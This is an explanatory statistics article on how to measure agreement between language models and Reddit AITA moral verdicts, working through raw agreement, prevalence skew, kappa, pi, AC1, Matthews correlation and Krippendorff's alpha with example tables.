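# Measuring agreement between language models and people on moral verdicts when one verdict dominates

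## Moral verdict data and the limits of counting matches

To test whether a language model judges moral questions as people do, researchers usually ask it for verdicts on a set of cases that people have already judged. The cases are often short accounts of quarrels between friends or relatives, and the model labels each one "at fault" or "not at fault", or "wrong" or "not wrong". The researchers then count the cases on which the model's verdict matches the human one. The share that match is the raw agreement, which machine-learning papers usually call accuracy.

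Raw agreement is easy to compute but can be misleading. In many collections of moral cases, people clear the person in question far more often than they blame them, so a model can match people most of the time by repeating the common verdict. Statisticians have devised coefficients to discount such matches, the best known of which is Cohen's kappa. These coefficients have their own problems, and all of them compare a model's verdict on a case with a human reference, meaning the human verdict that the model has to match.

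Studies build the human reference in different ways. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people label each of 500 short items and took the majority label. They treat this label as a practical point of comparison, without claiming that it is the moral truth. That seems the right way to read any agreement figure, because it measures closeness to particular people. Other researchers use verdicts that an online community has already reached. With a single label, a case that split people 55 to 45 counts as much as a unanimous one. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, instead keep the full spread of comments on each case, put the case to the model as many times as there are comments, and measure the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

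### The five AITA verdicts

Much of the data comes from r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where users describe a real conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Phrase | Is the poster at fault? | Is the other party at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | yes | no |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | no | yes |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | yes | yes |
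| NAH | No Assholes Here | no | no |
| INFO | More information needed | undecided | undecided |

Readers vote the comments up or down, and the verdict in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) becomes the official one, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) explain in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*. One popular comment could therefore in principle outweigh a majority of commenters who wrote the opposite. Some researchers take the verdict from the top comment, and others take it from the post's "flair", a label that records the outcome.

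The verdicts are heavily skewed towards NTA. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gathered posts from October 2022 to March 2023 and dropped deleted, very short and low-scoring ones, which left 10,826. The community's verdict was NTA on 76.4% of these posts, YTA on 17%, and each of the other three verdicts on roughly 2%. These percentages are the verdicts' prevalences, meaning the share of cases that the human reference assigns to each verdict.

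A model's verdict rates, the shares of posts to which it gives each verdict, need not resemble the human ones. Of the seven models in the study, all long superseded, GPT-4 gave NTA to 75% of the posts and Claude Haiku to 86.9%. Llama 2 7B gave NTA to 1% and YTA, which blames the poster alone, to 79.2%. The models also didn't agree much on particular posts. In one, the poster had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for an anxious 18-year-old sister. The community's verdict was YTA, while two models gave YTA, two NTA, two NAH and one ESH. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this post partly for its spread of verdicts, so it is an extreme case.

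Most comparisons reduce the five verdicts to two. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) groups YTA with ESH, since the poster is at fault in both, and NTA with NAH. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) uses the same grouping and leaves INFO out. With two verdicts, four numbers summarize all the matches and mismatches between a model and people.

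### A two-by-two table

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) published such a table in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*. They assembled 847 top-rated AITA posts and used the flair as the human verdict, with 454 posts labeled YTA and 393 labeled NTA (which here includes NAH). This nearly even split is very far from the forum's usual mix. They also removed ambiguous and contested cases. Five models judged each post: DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the models' majority vote, without ties, with the human verdict.

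| | Models: YTA | Models: NTA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: YTA | 276 | 155 | 431 |
| People: NTA | 38 | 344 | 382 |
| Total | 314 | 499 | 813 |

The 276 + 344 = 620 matches lie on the diagonal, so raw agreement is 620 out of 813, or 76.3%. People blamed the poster in 53.0% of these posts (the prevalence, from the row totals), while the models blamed the poster in only 38.6% (from the column totals).

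The other two cells hold the mismatches, which show that the models were more lenient than people. The models cleared 36.0% of the posters whom people had blamed (155 posters), but blamed only 9.9% of those whom people had cleared (38 posters). Li and colleagues compared these counts using McNemar's test, a test of whether two kinds of mismatch are equally common, and found that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 70.9, p < .001). A reader could not detect this leniency from the 76.3% agreement rate alone, because the rate would be the same if the two counts were swapped.

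The table omits 34 posts, presumably because the vote tied when a model failed to return a usable verdict, since five judges choosing between two verdicts cannot otherwise tie. Li and colleagues also report the majority vote's agreement over all 847 posts, 60.8% on YTA posts and 87.5% on NTA posts. These percentages can be reproduced only if ties count as mismatches, which makes raw agreement 620 out of 847, or 73.2%. Leaving the ties out raises it by three percentage points, and many papers would not mention which method they used.

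A model can blame posters about as often as people do and still often disagree with them about which posters to blame. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people on 73.8% of YTA posts and 74.8% of NTA posts, which means it blamed the poster in about 51% of all posts, close to the human rate of 54%. DeepSeek R1 blamed the poster less often, in about 43% of posts, yet its raw agreement with people was higher, at roughly 77% compared with Gemini's 74%.

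### Tables for other models

The four cells are harder to find for newer models. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on AITA posts, but only on posts whose top comment blames the poster. Those posts can fill only the first row of the table, and a model that blamed everyone would match every verdict. Machidon and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. But the items come from five tasks with different pairs of answers, such as "reasonable excuse" or "unreasonable excuse" in one and "option A better" or "option B better" in another, so the pooled figure does not correspond to any single two-by-two table.

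The data most comparable to Li and colleagues' table come from a slightly older paper, *Social Sycophancy* by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025). They gave eight models 2,000 YTA and 2,000 NTA posts, using the top comment as the human reference. They report how often each model cleared a poster whom people had blamed and how often it blamed one whom people had cleared. Multiplying those rates by 2,000 gives the cell counts to within about ten posts, since the published rates have two decimals.

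| Model and way of asking | Both YTA | People YTA, model NTA | People NTA, model YTA | Both NTA | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five models (Li and colleagues) | 276 | 155 | 38 | 344 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o, one-word verdict (Cheng and colleagues) | 960 | 1,040 | 100 | 1,900 | 72% |
| GPT-4o, free reply (Cheng and colleagues) | 1,280 | 720 | 420 | 1,580 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one-word verdict (Cheng and colleagues) | 1,640 | 360 | 940 | 1,060 | 68% |

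GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are four points apart in raw agreement, but they disagree with people in opposite directions. GPT-4o cleared more than half of the posters whom people had blamed, while Gemini 1.5 Flash blamed nearly half of those whom people had cleared.

Raw agreement is 72% in both GPT-4o rows, but the mismatches shifted by hundreds of posts between them. In one row, the model could answer only "YTA" or "NTA". In the other, it replied freely, and a second model decided whether the reply implied that the poster had done anything wrong. Part of the shift occurred because Cheng and colleagues counted any acknowledgement of wrongdoing as YTA.

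The wording of the prompt can also push verdicts in the opposite direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models AITA dilemmas under several sets of instructions. The models blamed the poster alone in 38.2% of answers when the prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation, but in only 9.2% when it contained just the dilemma, with no instruction to judge. A published verdict rate therefore applies to a model combined with a particular prompt, not to the model alone.

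It should be possible to make a table for a somewhat newer model by counting verdicts in a later data release from Cheng's group. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the release as covering eleven models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 posts where people blamed the poster and 2,000 other posts, with a separate YTA-or-NTA verdict from each model.

### The constant judge

A useful check on any agreement figure is the score of a constant judge, which gives every case the most common verdict without reading it. On the AITA posts of Li and colleagues, this judge would always answer YTA and match people on 431 of 813 posts (53.0%), well below the models' 76.3%. On the AITA posts of Sachdeva and van Nuenen, which have the forum's natural skew, it would always answer NTA and match people on 76.4%, about the same score as the five capable models got on Li and colleagues' posts.

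Real models sometimes come close to this imaginary one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows small models through the stages of their training and finds that the base checkpoints, saved before a model is trained to act as an assistant, give nearly every post the same label. Finished models can also favor one label heavily. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) finds that GPT-4.1 puts on average about 90% of its probability on NTA for AITA posts and 8% on YTA. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 posts on which at least 70% of the human verdicts agreed, each rewritten with different genders. GPT-5 mini blamed the poster in 18% of the rewritten posts, Llama-3.1-70B in 8%, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 in 4%. They left the distilled model out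 of one analysis because it answered NTA so uniformly that there was little to compare.

Where people seldom blame the poster, a model that judges carefully will seldom do so either, so a low rate of blame doesn't show that a model is ignoring the cases. Only the case-by-case table can distinguish a model that blames the same 10% of posters that people do from one that blames a random 10%.

The skew of the sample also changes raw agreement even when the model stays the same. Suppose the majority vote in Li and colleagues' study still matched 64.0% of YTA verdicts and 90.1% of NTA verdicts, but the sample had the natural mix of the two. Among Sachdeva and van Nuenen's posts with one of those verdicts, about 82% are NTA. With that mix, raw agreement would rise from 76% to about 85%. The constant judge's agreement would rise from 53% to 82%, so the models' lead over it would shrink from 23 points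 to about three.

Even that probably favors the models, because Li and colleagues had removed the contested posts. In Russo and colleagues' data, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 0.25 on average, and by about 0.34 on the dilemmas that divided people most. On a natural sample that included the hard cases, the models might well have lower raw agreement than the constant judge. It would be odd to call them worse judges for that reason, since they would still identify many of the posters whom people blamed, while the constant judge would identify none.

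The problem also arises outside moral verdicts. *Listening to the Workforce* (2026) used a language model to code construction workers' social media posts for attitudes to safety. It did not use raw accuracy as its main measure because the code "absent" was so common that it would have inflated the figure.

A chance correction tries to remove the matches that the two sets of verdict rates would produce even if the verdicts on each case were unrelated. Shuffling a model's verdicts among the posts shows how many there would be, because it keeps the rates of YTA and NTA but breaks any link between verdict and post. If the model and the community each give NTA 80% of the time, about 68% of the shuffled verdicts will still match. Kappa and its closest relatives score that level as zero and measure what fraction of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the real verdicts cover. The constant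 judge scores zero because shuffling its verdicts changes nothing.

The coefficients estimate the level of chance differently, so one table can yield several values. They can also be low when the raw figures are close. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, GPT-4's rate of NTA verdicts was within two points of the community's, but its agreement with the community was 0.34 by Krippendorff's alpha, one of these coefficients, on which 1 is perfect agreement.

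## Computing kappa and its rivals from one table

Most chance-corrected coefficients come from a single formula:

coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is the difference between observed and chance agreement, divided by the difference between perfect and chance agreement. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio write three of the best-known coefficients in this form, which differ only in how they calculate chance agreement.

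We can compute kappa and its rivals from Li and colleagues' table of 813 posts. The models' majority vote matched people on 276 YTA posts and 344 NTA posts, cleared 155 posters whom people had blamed, and blamed 38 whom people had cleared. Raw agreement is 620/813, or 0.763. People blamed the poster in 431 posts, a rate of 0.530, and the models did so in 314, a rate of 0.386.

| | YTA | NTA |
|---|---|---|
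| People | 431/813 = 0.530 | 382/813 = 0.470 |
| Models | 314/813 = 0.386 | 499/813 = 0.614 |
| Both pooled | 745/1,626 = 0.458 | 881/1,626 = 0.542 |

The results below come from the full fractions, so a reader who works from the rounded rates may get a slightly different last digit.

### Bennett's S and PABAK

The simplest chance term depends only on how many verdicts are available. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed it in 1954 for a coefficient they called S. Two raters who choose at random between two equally likely verdicts will match half the time, and with three verdicts they will match a third of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 1 divided by the number of verdicts, which is 0.5 here:

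S = (0.763 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.525

With two verdicts, S equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it always ranks models in the same order as raw agreement does.

Other researchers reinvented S several times. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter, lists six independent versions from 1945 to 1981, including the G-index of Holley and Guilford and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient. With two verdicts, all of these give the same value for the same table.

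PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, also gives the same number, although Byrt, Bishop and Carlin reached it in 1993 by adjusting Cohen's kappa. They replaced the two matching cells by their average and the two mismatching cells by theirs. In the 813-post table, 276 and 344 both become 310, while 155 and 38 both become 96.5. Each rater now gives each verdict to half the posts, and kappa for the adjusted table is 0.525. Averaging the matches removes the effect of prevalence, and averaging the mismatches removes bias, which in statistics means a difference between the raters' verdict rates. Here that bias is the models' leniency, Li and colleagues' main finding.

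William Scott pointed out in 1955 that a researcher can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. AITA has five verdicts, and counting all five as available in the 813-post table would lower chance agreement to 0.2 and raise S from 0.525 to 0.703 without changing any verdict. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* dismisses this objection on the ground that padding the scale is malpractice, which no statistic can prevent. That seems too quick for moral verdicts, since a researcher could offer all five in good faith and find that the models hardly ever use three of them.

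### Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa

Scott's alternative, called pi, estimates chance agreement from the verdicts that the raters actually gave. He reasoned that a random verdict, whoever gives it, would follow the real distribution of cases among the categories. The best estimate of that distribution comes from pooling the two raters' verdicts. In the pooled verdicts, 45.8% are YTA and 54.2% NTA, so two random draws match with this probability:

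chance = 0.458² + 0.542² = 0.210 + 0.294 = 0.503

pi = (0.763 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.522

The psychologist Jacob Cohen objected to the pooling when he introduced kappa in 1960. As Gwet (2002), in *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, explains, pooling erases any difference between the two raters' habits. Cohen kept the rates separate and multiplied one rater's rate by the other's:

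chance = (0.530 × 0.386) + (0.470 × 0.614) = 0.205 + 0.288 = 0.493

kappa = (0.763 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) = 0.532

The same calculation is easier to picture as counts of posts. If the models' 314 YTA and 499 NTA verdicts had no connection to people's verdicts, the two sides would match on about 401 posts. They matched on 620, which is 219 more. A perfect model would have matched on all 813, which is 412 more than 401, and 219 is 53% of 412.

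For two verdicts, Scott's chance term exceeds Cohen's by half the square of the gap between the raters' YTA rates. The gap here is 0.144, so the difference is about 0.010. Pi can therefore never exceed kappa, and the two are equal only when both raters have the same YTA rate.

Scott's assumption of a shared rate makes most sense for two coders with the same training who should be interchangeable. A model and a Reddit community are not interchangeable, and nobody expects them to share one underlying rate of blame, so Cohen's separate rates seem to fit better. The drawback is that, if raw agreement stays the same, a wider gap between the rates raises kappa relative to pi, so a model can get a slightly higher kappa because it is much more lenient than people.

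Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two raters and missing verdicts, is almost identical to pi in this simple case (also 0.522). With two raters and no missing data, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, and the approximation gets worse as the two raters' verdict rates move apart. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for language researchers, equates the two measures under those conditions.

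### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet thought that Scott and Cohen both set the chance level too high when one category dominates. In his view, raters agree by chance only if at least one of them has classified the case at random. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he builds the chance term of his coefficient, AC1, from two parts.

The first part is the probability that the raters match when at least one of them is guessing. Gwet takes a guess to be a fair coin toss, so this is 1/2. The second part is the share of cases that involve a guess. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it with 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled rate of one verdict. This quantity is 1 when the raters use the two verdicts equally and falls towards 0 as one verdict takes over. Multiplying the parts gives 2p(1 − p):

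chance = 2 × 0.458 × 0.542 = 0.497

AC1 = (0.763 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) = 0.529

With two verdicts, the chance terms of AC1 and pi add up to 1, and AC1's is never the larger. For more than two verdicts, Gwet sums p(1 − p) over all of them and divides by the number of verdicts minus one, so unused verdicts inflate AC1 as well as S. If five verdicts were available, AC1 for the 813-post table would be 0.729. Pi and kappa would not change, because a verdict that nobody uses adds nothing to their chance terms.

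### Matthews correlation

Machine-learning papers often report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which doesn't use the common formula. If *a* and *d* are the two matching cells of the table and *b* and *c* the two mismatching ones, it equals (ad − bc) divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For the 813 posts:

(276 × 344 − 155 × 38) / √(431 × 382 × 314 × 499) = 89,054 / 160,615 = 0.554

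Matthews introduced his correlation coefficient in 1975, but *The Dutch Draw* (2022) notes that it has the same definition as the phi coefficient, which Yule had published in 1912. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* points out that it is also the Pearson correlation between verdicts coded as 0 or 1.

Kappa and the Matthews correlation can both be computed from how far the mismatches fall below the numbers expected by chance. If the verdicts were unrelated, people would blame and the models would clear about 264.5 posters. The actual number is 155, which is 41% lower. People would clear and the models would blame about 147.5, but the actual number is 38, which is 74% lower. Kappa is the harmonic mean of these two reductions, and the Matthews correlation is their geometric mean, as *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* sets out. A harmonic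 mean of positive numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so the Matthews correlation is at least as high as kappa whenever both are positive. The two coefficients are equal when both raters have the same verdict rates. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that they always have the same sign.

In *The Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) is More Informative Than Cohen's Kappa*, Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) recommend the MCC over kappa for judging two-category classifiers. Artstein and Poesio consider correlation coefficients unsuitable for measuring agreement, but this objection is weaker when there are only two verdicts, because the correlation can then reach 1 only if every verdict matches.

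But the choice can still matter, as Cheng and colleagues' GPT-4o results illustrate. GPT-4o matched people on 71.5% of posts whether it gave a one-word verdict or a free reply, and kappa is 0.43 both times. The Matthews correlation, however, is 0.49 for the one-word verdicts and 0.43 for the free replies. The one-word verdicts score higher even though they blamed only 27% of posters, while the free replies blamed 43% and people blamed half. The higher score makes sense if the aim is to predict people's verdicts from the model's, because GPT-4o's rare one-word YTA was a strong sign that people had said YTA too. It is harder to defend as a measure of agreement between the model and people.

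### Why the values are so close

The four coefficients that share the common formula give nearly the same answer on the 813 posts.

| Coefficient | What sets the chance level | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S or PABAK | The number of verdicts | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| Scott's pi | The pooled verdict rates | 0.503 | 0.522 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own verdict rates | 0.493 | 0.532 |
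| Gwet's AC1 | The pooled rates, used to estimate guessing | 0.497 | 0.529 |

The coefficients are close because every chance term approaches 0.5 as the verdicts become balanced. Their closeness doesn't show that they measure the same thing, since their assumptions have little in common. Kappa's chance term, for example, equals 0.5 + 2ab, where a and b are the amounts by which people's and the models' YTA rates exceed one half. Here a is 0.030 and b is −0.114, so kappa's chance term is just under 0.5.

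If people's verdicts split exactly in half, one of those distances is zero and kappa's chance term is 0.5 whatever verdicts the model gives. Cheng and colleagues used an evenly split sample, which is why kappa was the same for both versions of GPT-4o. On any such sample, kappa is raw agreement on a different scale, so reporting it alongside accuracy adds no information. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* derives the general version of this result and shows that it does not hold for the Matthews correlation.

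Small textbook examples show the same closeness and where the values start to diverge. The table below adds AC1 for Artstein and Poesio's example, S for Gwet's, and the Matthews correlation for all three.

| Example | Rates of one category for the two raters | Raw agreement | S | Pi | Kappa | AC1 | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwet (2002) | 49% and 46% | 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
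| *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* | 55% and 40% | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| Artstein and Poesio | 40% and 30% | 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.450 | 0.356 |

The pooled split in the last row is only 65 to 35, much less skewed than AITA, but the highest and lowest coefficients already differ by 0.11. A researcher can use any of these coefficients on a nearly balanced table without changing the conclusion, so the choice matters only when the data are skewed.

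### What 0, 1 and negative values mean

When every verdict matches, all the coefficients equal 1 unless both raters use only one verdict. In that case, chance agreement is 1 for both kappa and pi, and the formula divides zero by zero. The Matthews correlation is undefined whenever either rater uses only one verdict. Software may hide this problem. Gwet, for instance, replaced a chance agreement of 1 with 0.99999 in his simulations so that kappa and pi would always have a value.

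Zero means something slightly different for each coefficient. Kappa is zero when the raters agree exactly as often as they would if their verdicts were unrelated but each rater gave each verdict at the same rate as before. This can happen even when raw agreement is high, as in an example from the teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, where it is 68%. With two possible verdicts, S is zero when the raters agree on exactly half of the cases. Pi and AC1 are zero when agreement equals their own chance terms. A model whose verdicts are unrelated to people's will therefore score zero on kappa but not necessarily on the others.

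Three imaginary judges of the 813 posts show how the measures differ. The shuffled judge has the models' real verdicts, reassigned to posts at random, and its row gives the average over all shuffles. The constant judge always says YTA, and the contrary judge always gives the opposite of people's verdict.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Pi | PABAK | AC1 | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
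| Models' majority vote | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Shuffled judge | 0.49 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Constant judge | 0.53 | 0 | −0.31 | 0.06 | 0.27 | undefined |
| Contrary judge | 0 | −0.99 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only kappa gives the constant judge exactly zero. Pi gives it a clearly negative value because 77% of the pooled verdicts are YTA, and two raters who each chose YTA at random at that rate would agree more often than the judge and people do. AC1 gives it 0.27 because the same imbalance lowers AC1's chance term. People's verdicts are nearly balanced in this sample, so the coefficients can evidently differ when only the model's verdicts are skewed.

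A negative value means the raters match less often than the benchmark. Slightly negative values need no special explanation, because two unrelated sets of verdicts fall a little below the benchmark about as often as a little above it. A strongly negative value would mean the model tends to blame the posters whom people clear. With two verdicts, S, pi and AC1 all reach −1 when the raters never match, but kappa reaches −1 only if each rater also uses both verdicts equally. If people blamed 20% of posters and a model blamed the other 80%, kappa would be only −0.47. The size of a negative kappa is therefore hard to interpret, and its sign is more useful.

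### Why kappa often cannot reach 1

Two raters who use a verdict at different rates must disagree somewhere. People said YTA 431 times and the models 314 times, so at least 117 posts had to be mismatches. In the best case, all 314 of the models' YTA verdicts would have fallen on posters whom people also blamed. The two sides would then have matched on 696 posts, or 85.6%, and kappa would have been:

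(0.856 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) = 0.716

This is kappa's maximum for these verdict rates. The rates limit raw agreement, so they limit the other coefficients too. Pi, PABAK and AC1 could not exceed about 0.71, and the Matthews correlation could not exceed 0.75.

Some researchers divide kappa by its maximum to show how well a model did given its verdict rates. Here that gives 0.532/0.716 = 0.742, which looks much better. But 0.742 is also the reduction, relative to chance, in just one kind of mismatch, the 38 posters whom the models blamed and people cleared. Dividing by the maximum treats the gap in verdict rates as fixed, but the models' leniency is part of how they disagree with people. The ratio therefore shouldn't replace kappa, though the maximum is worth reporting alongside kappa because it shows how much of the shortfall comes from verdict rates alone.

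### What chance means for a model that does not guess

The word "chance" suggests that some matches were lucky guesses. That is an awkward description of a language model, which can give reasons for its verdict and will normally return the same one every time if random sampling is turned off. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's prompt for AITA verdicts asked for a paragraph of explanation and offered INFO as an answer, so the model didn't have to guess even in doubtful cases. The human reference isn't a guess either, since it usually records the outcome of a vote.

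Statisticians disagree about what chance agreement is. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* describes two possibilities: an uncertain rater might toss a fair coin or pick each verdict at that rater's usual rate. The chapter argues that Cohen's chance term is a real probability of agreement only if the two raters' verdicts are independent, which they are not when the raters agree well. It also cites Klaus Krippendorff's complaint that statistical independence has little to do with how people code material.

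These objections are right if the chance term is supposed to count the lucky matches in the data. Cohen's description of kappa as the agreement left after removing chance agreement encourages that reading, but the calculation doesn't need it. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, describe chance agreement as agreement that could arise even if the raters had no systematic tendency to classify the same subjects alike. On this view, kappa's chance term is a benchmark that can be computed without any theory of how either rater reached a verdict. Shuffling the models' verdicts among the 813 posts would give 401 matches on average, and about 95% of shuffles would give between 373 and 429. The real count of 620 is far outside that range, so the models' verdicts depend on something in the posts that also affects people's verdicts.

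Gwet's model, in which every verdict is either a fair coin toss or correct, implies a higher figure than AC1 gives. Two correct verdicts always match, so at least one side must have guessed on each of the 193 posts where the verdicts differ. Guesses match as often as they miss, which implies another 193 lucky matches. Removing those leaves 620 posts, of which 427 are genuine matches, or 0.69, well above the 0.53 from AC1. AC1 is lower because its formula puts the share of posts involving a guess at 99%, whereas the mismatches imply only 47%. Gwet's own analysis shows that AC1, which he designed for skewed data, underestimates its target most when prevalence is near 50%, as it is here.

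It would be a mistake to prefer 0.69 because of the account of guessing behind it. Under that account, every post has a correct verdict that both sides give whenever they aren't guessing, so it can't describe a model and a community that hold different moral views. Li and colleagues' models were consistently more lenient than people, and random guessing would not produce that pattern.

The kappa of 0.53 leaves out 401 of the models' 620 matches, the number expected by chance, but the models may have judged every one of those posts on its merits. Some of their agreement with people may even come from a sound general sense of how often posters are at fault. Kappa leaves that out too, because it measures only whether the models and people blame the same posters.

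## Using Krippendorff's alpha with several raters and several verdicts

The coefficients computed so far compare two raters who have both judged every case. Many studies have more raters than that, and a model may refuse to judge some posts. Krippendorff's alpha, which emerged in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), copes with both. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

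alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two verdicts on the same case. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two verdicts in the data, whichever cases they belong to. In the simplest version, two verdicts are at distance 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, so each average is the share of pairs that don't match. Alpha is 1 when raters never disagree about a case. It is 0 when two verdicts on the same case differ as much, on average, as two verdicts drawn from the whole dataset.

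### Building a coincidence table

Suppose two people and a model judge six AITA posts, and the model refuses to judge one of them.

| Post | Person A | Person B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NTA | NTA | NTA |
| 2 | NTA | NTA | YTA |
| 3 | YTA | YTA | YTA |
| 4 | NTA | NTA | (missing) |
| 5 | YTA | ESH | YTA |
| 6 | NTA | NTA | NTA |

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, pairs up the verdicts within each post and counts every pair in both directions. Each pair's weight is 1 divided by one less than the number of verdicts on the post. Post 2 has three verdicts and therefore six ordered pairs, each with a weight of one half. Two of the pairs are NTA with NTA, two are NTA with YTA, and two are YTA with NTA, so the post adds 1 to each of those cells. Post 4 has two verdicts, both NTA. Its two ordered pairs have a weight of 1 each, so the post adds 2 to the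 cell for NTA with NTA. These weights make each verdict count once, however many raters judged the post.

Adding up all six posts gives the coincidence table:

| | NTA | YTA | ESH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| YTA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| ESH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |

The table looks like the two-by-two tables used for kappa, but it counts verdicts instead of posts and doesn't record who gave them. The cells off the diagonal hold the mismatches, which come to 4 out of 17:

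observed disagreement = 4/17 = 0.235

For the expected disagreement, draw one of the 17 verdicts at random and then another from the remaining 16. There are 17 × 16 = 272 ways to do this, and 152 of them give two different verdicts:

expected disagreement = 152/272 = 0.559

alpha = 1 − 0.235/0.559 = 0.579

Post 4 still contributes its two verdicts. If two of its three verdicts had been missing, the third would have had nothing to be compared with and would have dropped out of the calculation. Deleting post 4 instead lowers alpha to 0.55, and counting the refusal as a fourth kind of verdict lowers it to 0.45. A refusal differs from INFO, which is itself a verdict. When a model refused, Sachdeva and van Nuenen either repeated the query or recorded INFO. This made little difference because models refused fewer than 0.1% of queries. For a model that refuses more often, treating refusals as missing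 verdicts would be safer.

A single alpha for the whole group can also obscure how well the model agrees with people, because it includes the agreement between the people themselves. In this example the group alpha is 0.58. The two people have an alpha of 0.69 with each other, while the model has 0.64 with person A and only 0.38 with person B. Researchers studying how well a model agrees with people should report these pairwise values too.

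### Choosing a distance

Krippendorff's formula allows other distances for verdicts that have an order. There are three common choices:

- Nominal distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch.
- Ordinal distance depends on how many of the verdicts in the data lie between two ranks. It takes half the verdicts at each of the two ranks, adds all those in between, and squares the total.
- Interval distance is the squared difference between two numbers, so a gap of 3 counts nine times as much as a gap of 1.

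Krippendorff computes alpha with different distances for one data set, in which four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items, with some values missing. Alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. It rises because many of the mismatches are between neighboring values, which count as small disagreements under the ordinal and interval distances. Counting them as small is reasonable if the numbers are ratings of how wrong an act was.

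Four of the AITA verdicts (NTA, YTA, NAH and ESH) combine answers to two questions, whether the poster is at fault and whether the other party is. NTA and YTA differ on both, as do NAH and ESH, while every other pair differs on one. The four verdicts therefore form a square, and placing them on a line would distort the distances between them. INFO has no natural position among them. Nominal distance avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on order.

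Numbering unordered verdicts and then applying one of the other distances can give very different values of alpha, depending on which verdict gets which number. The table below shows the results for the six posts above when the verdicts are coded 0, 1 and 2 in three different orders.

| Order of the codes | Nominal | Ordinal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA, YTA, ESH | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| NTA, ESH, YTA | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
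| ESH, NTA, YTA | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The last row numbers the verdicts in alphabetical order, as software often does when it turns labels into numbers. This puts YTA and ESH two steps apart, so the single mismatch on post 5 counts four times as much as the one on post 2. Interval alpha falls from 0.70 to 0.15, even though the verdicts are the same.

A researcher could define the distance between two AITA verdicts as the number of parties (the poster and the other side) on whose blame they differ. NTA against YTA would then be a larger disagreement than NTA against NAH. This seems defensible for the four verdicts that assign or withhold blame, provided the researcher reports the choice and explains how they treat INFO. With only two verdicts, the choice of distance doesn't matter, because there is only one possible mismatch and its size cancels out of the formula.

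### Why unrelated verdicts can give a negative alpha

For two raters, nominal distance and no missing verdicts, alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. If N is the number of cases,

alpha = pi + (1 − pi)/(2N)

The correction arises because alpha draws its two random verdicts without replacement. It can matter in small samples. In Krippendorff's simplest example, where two observers give the same answer on six of ten items, pi is 0.048 and alpha is 0.095. For the 813 AITA posts of Li and colleagues, the correction is about 0.0003.

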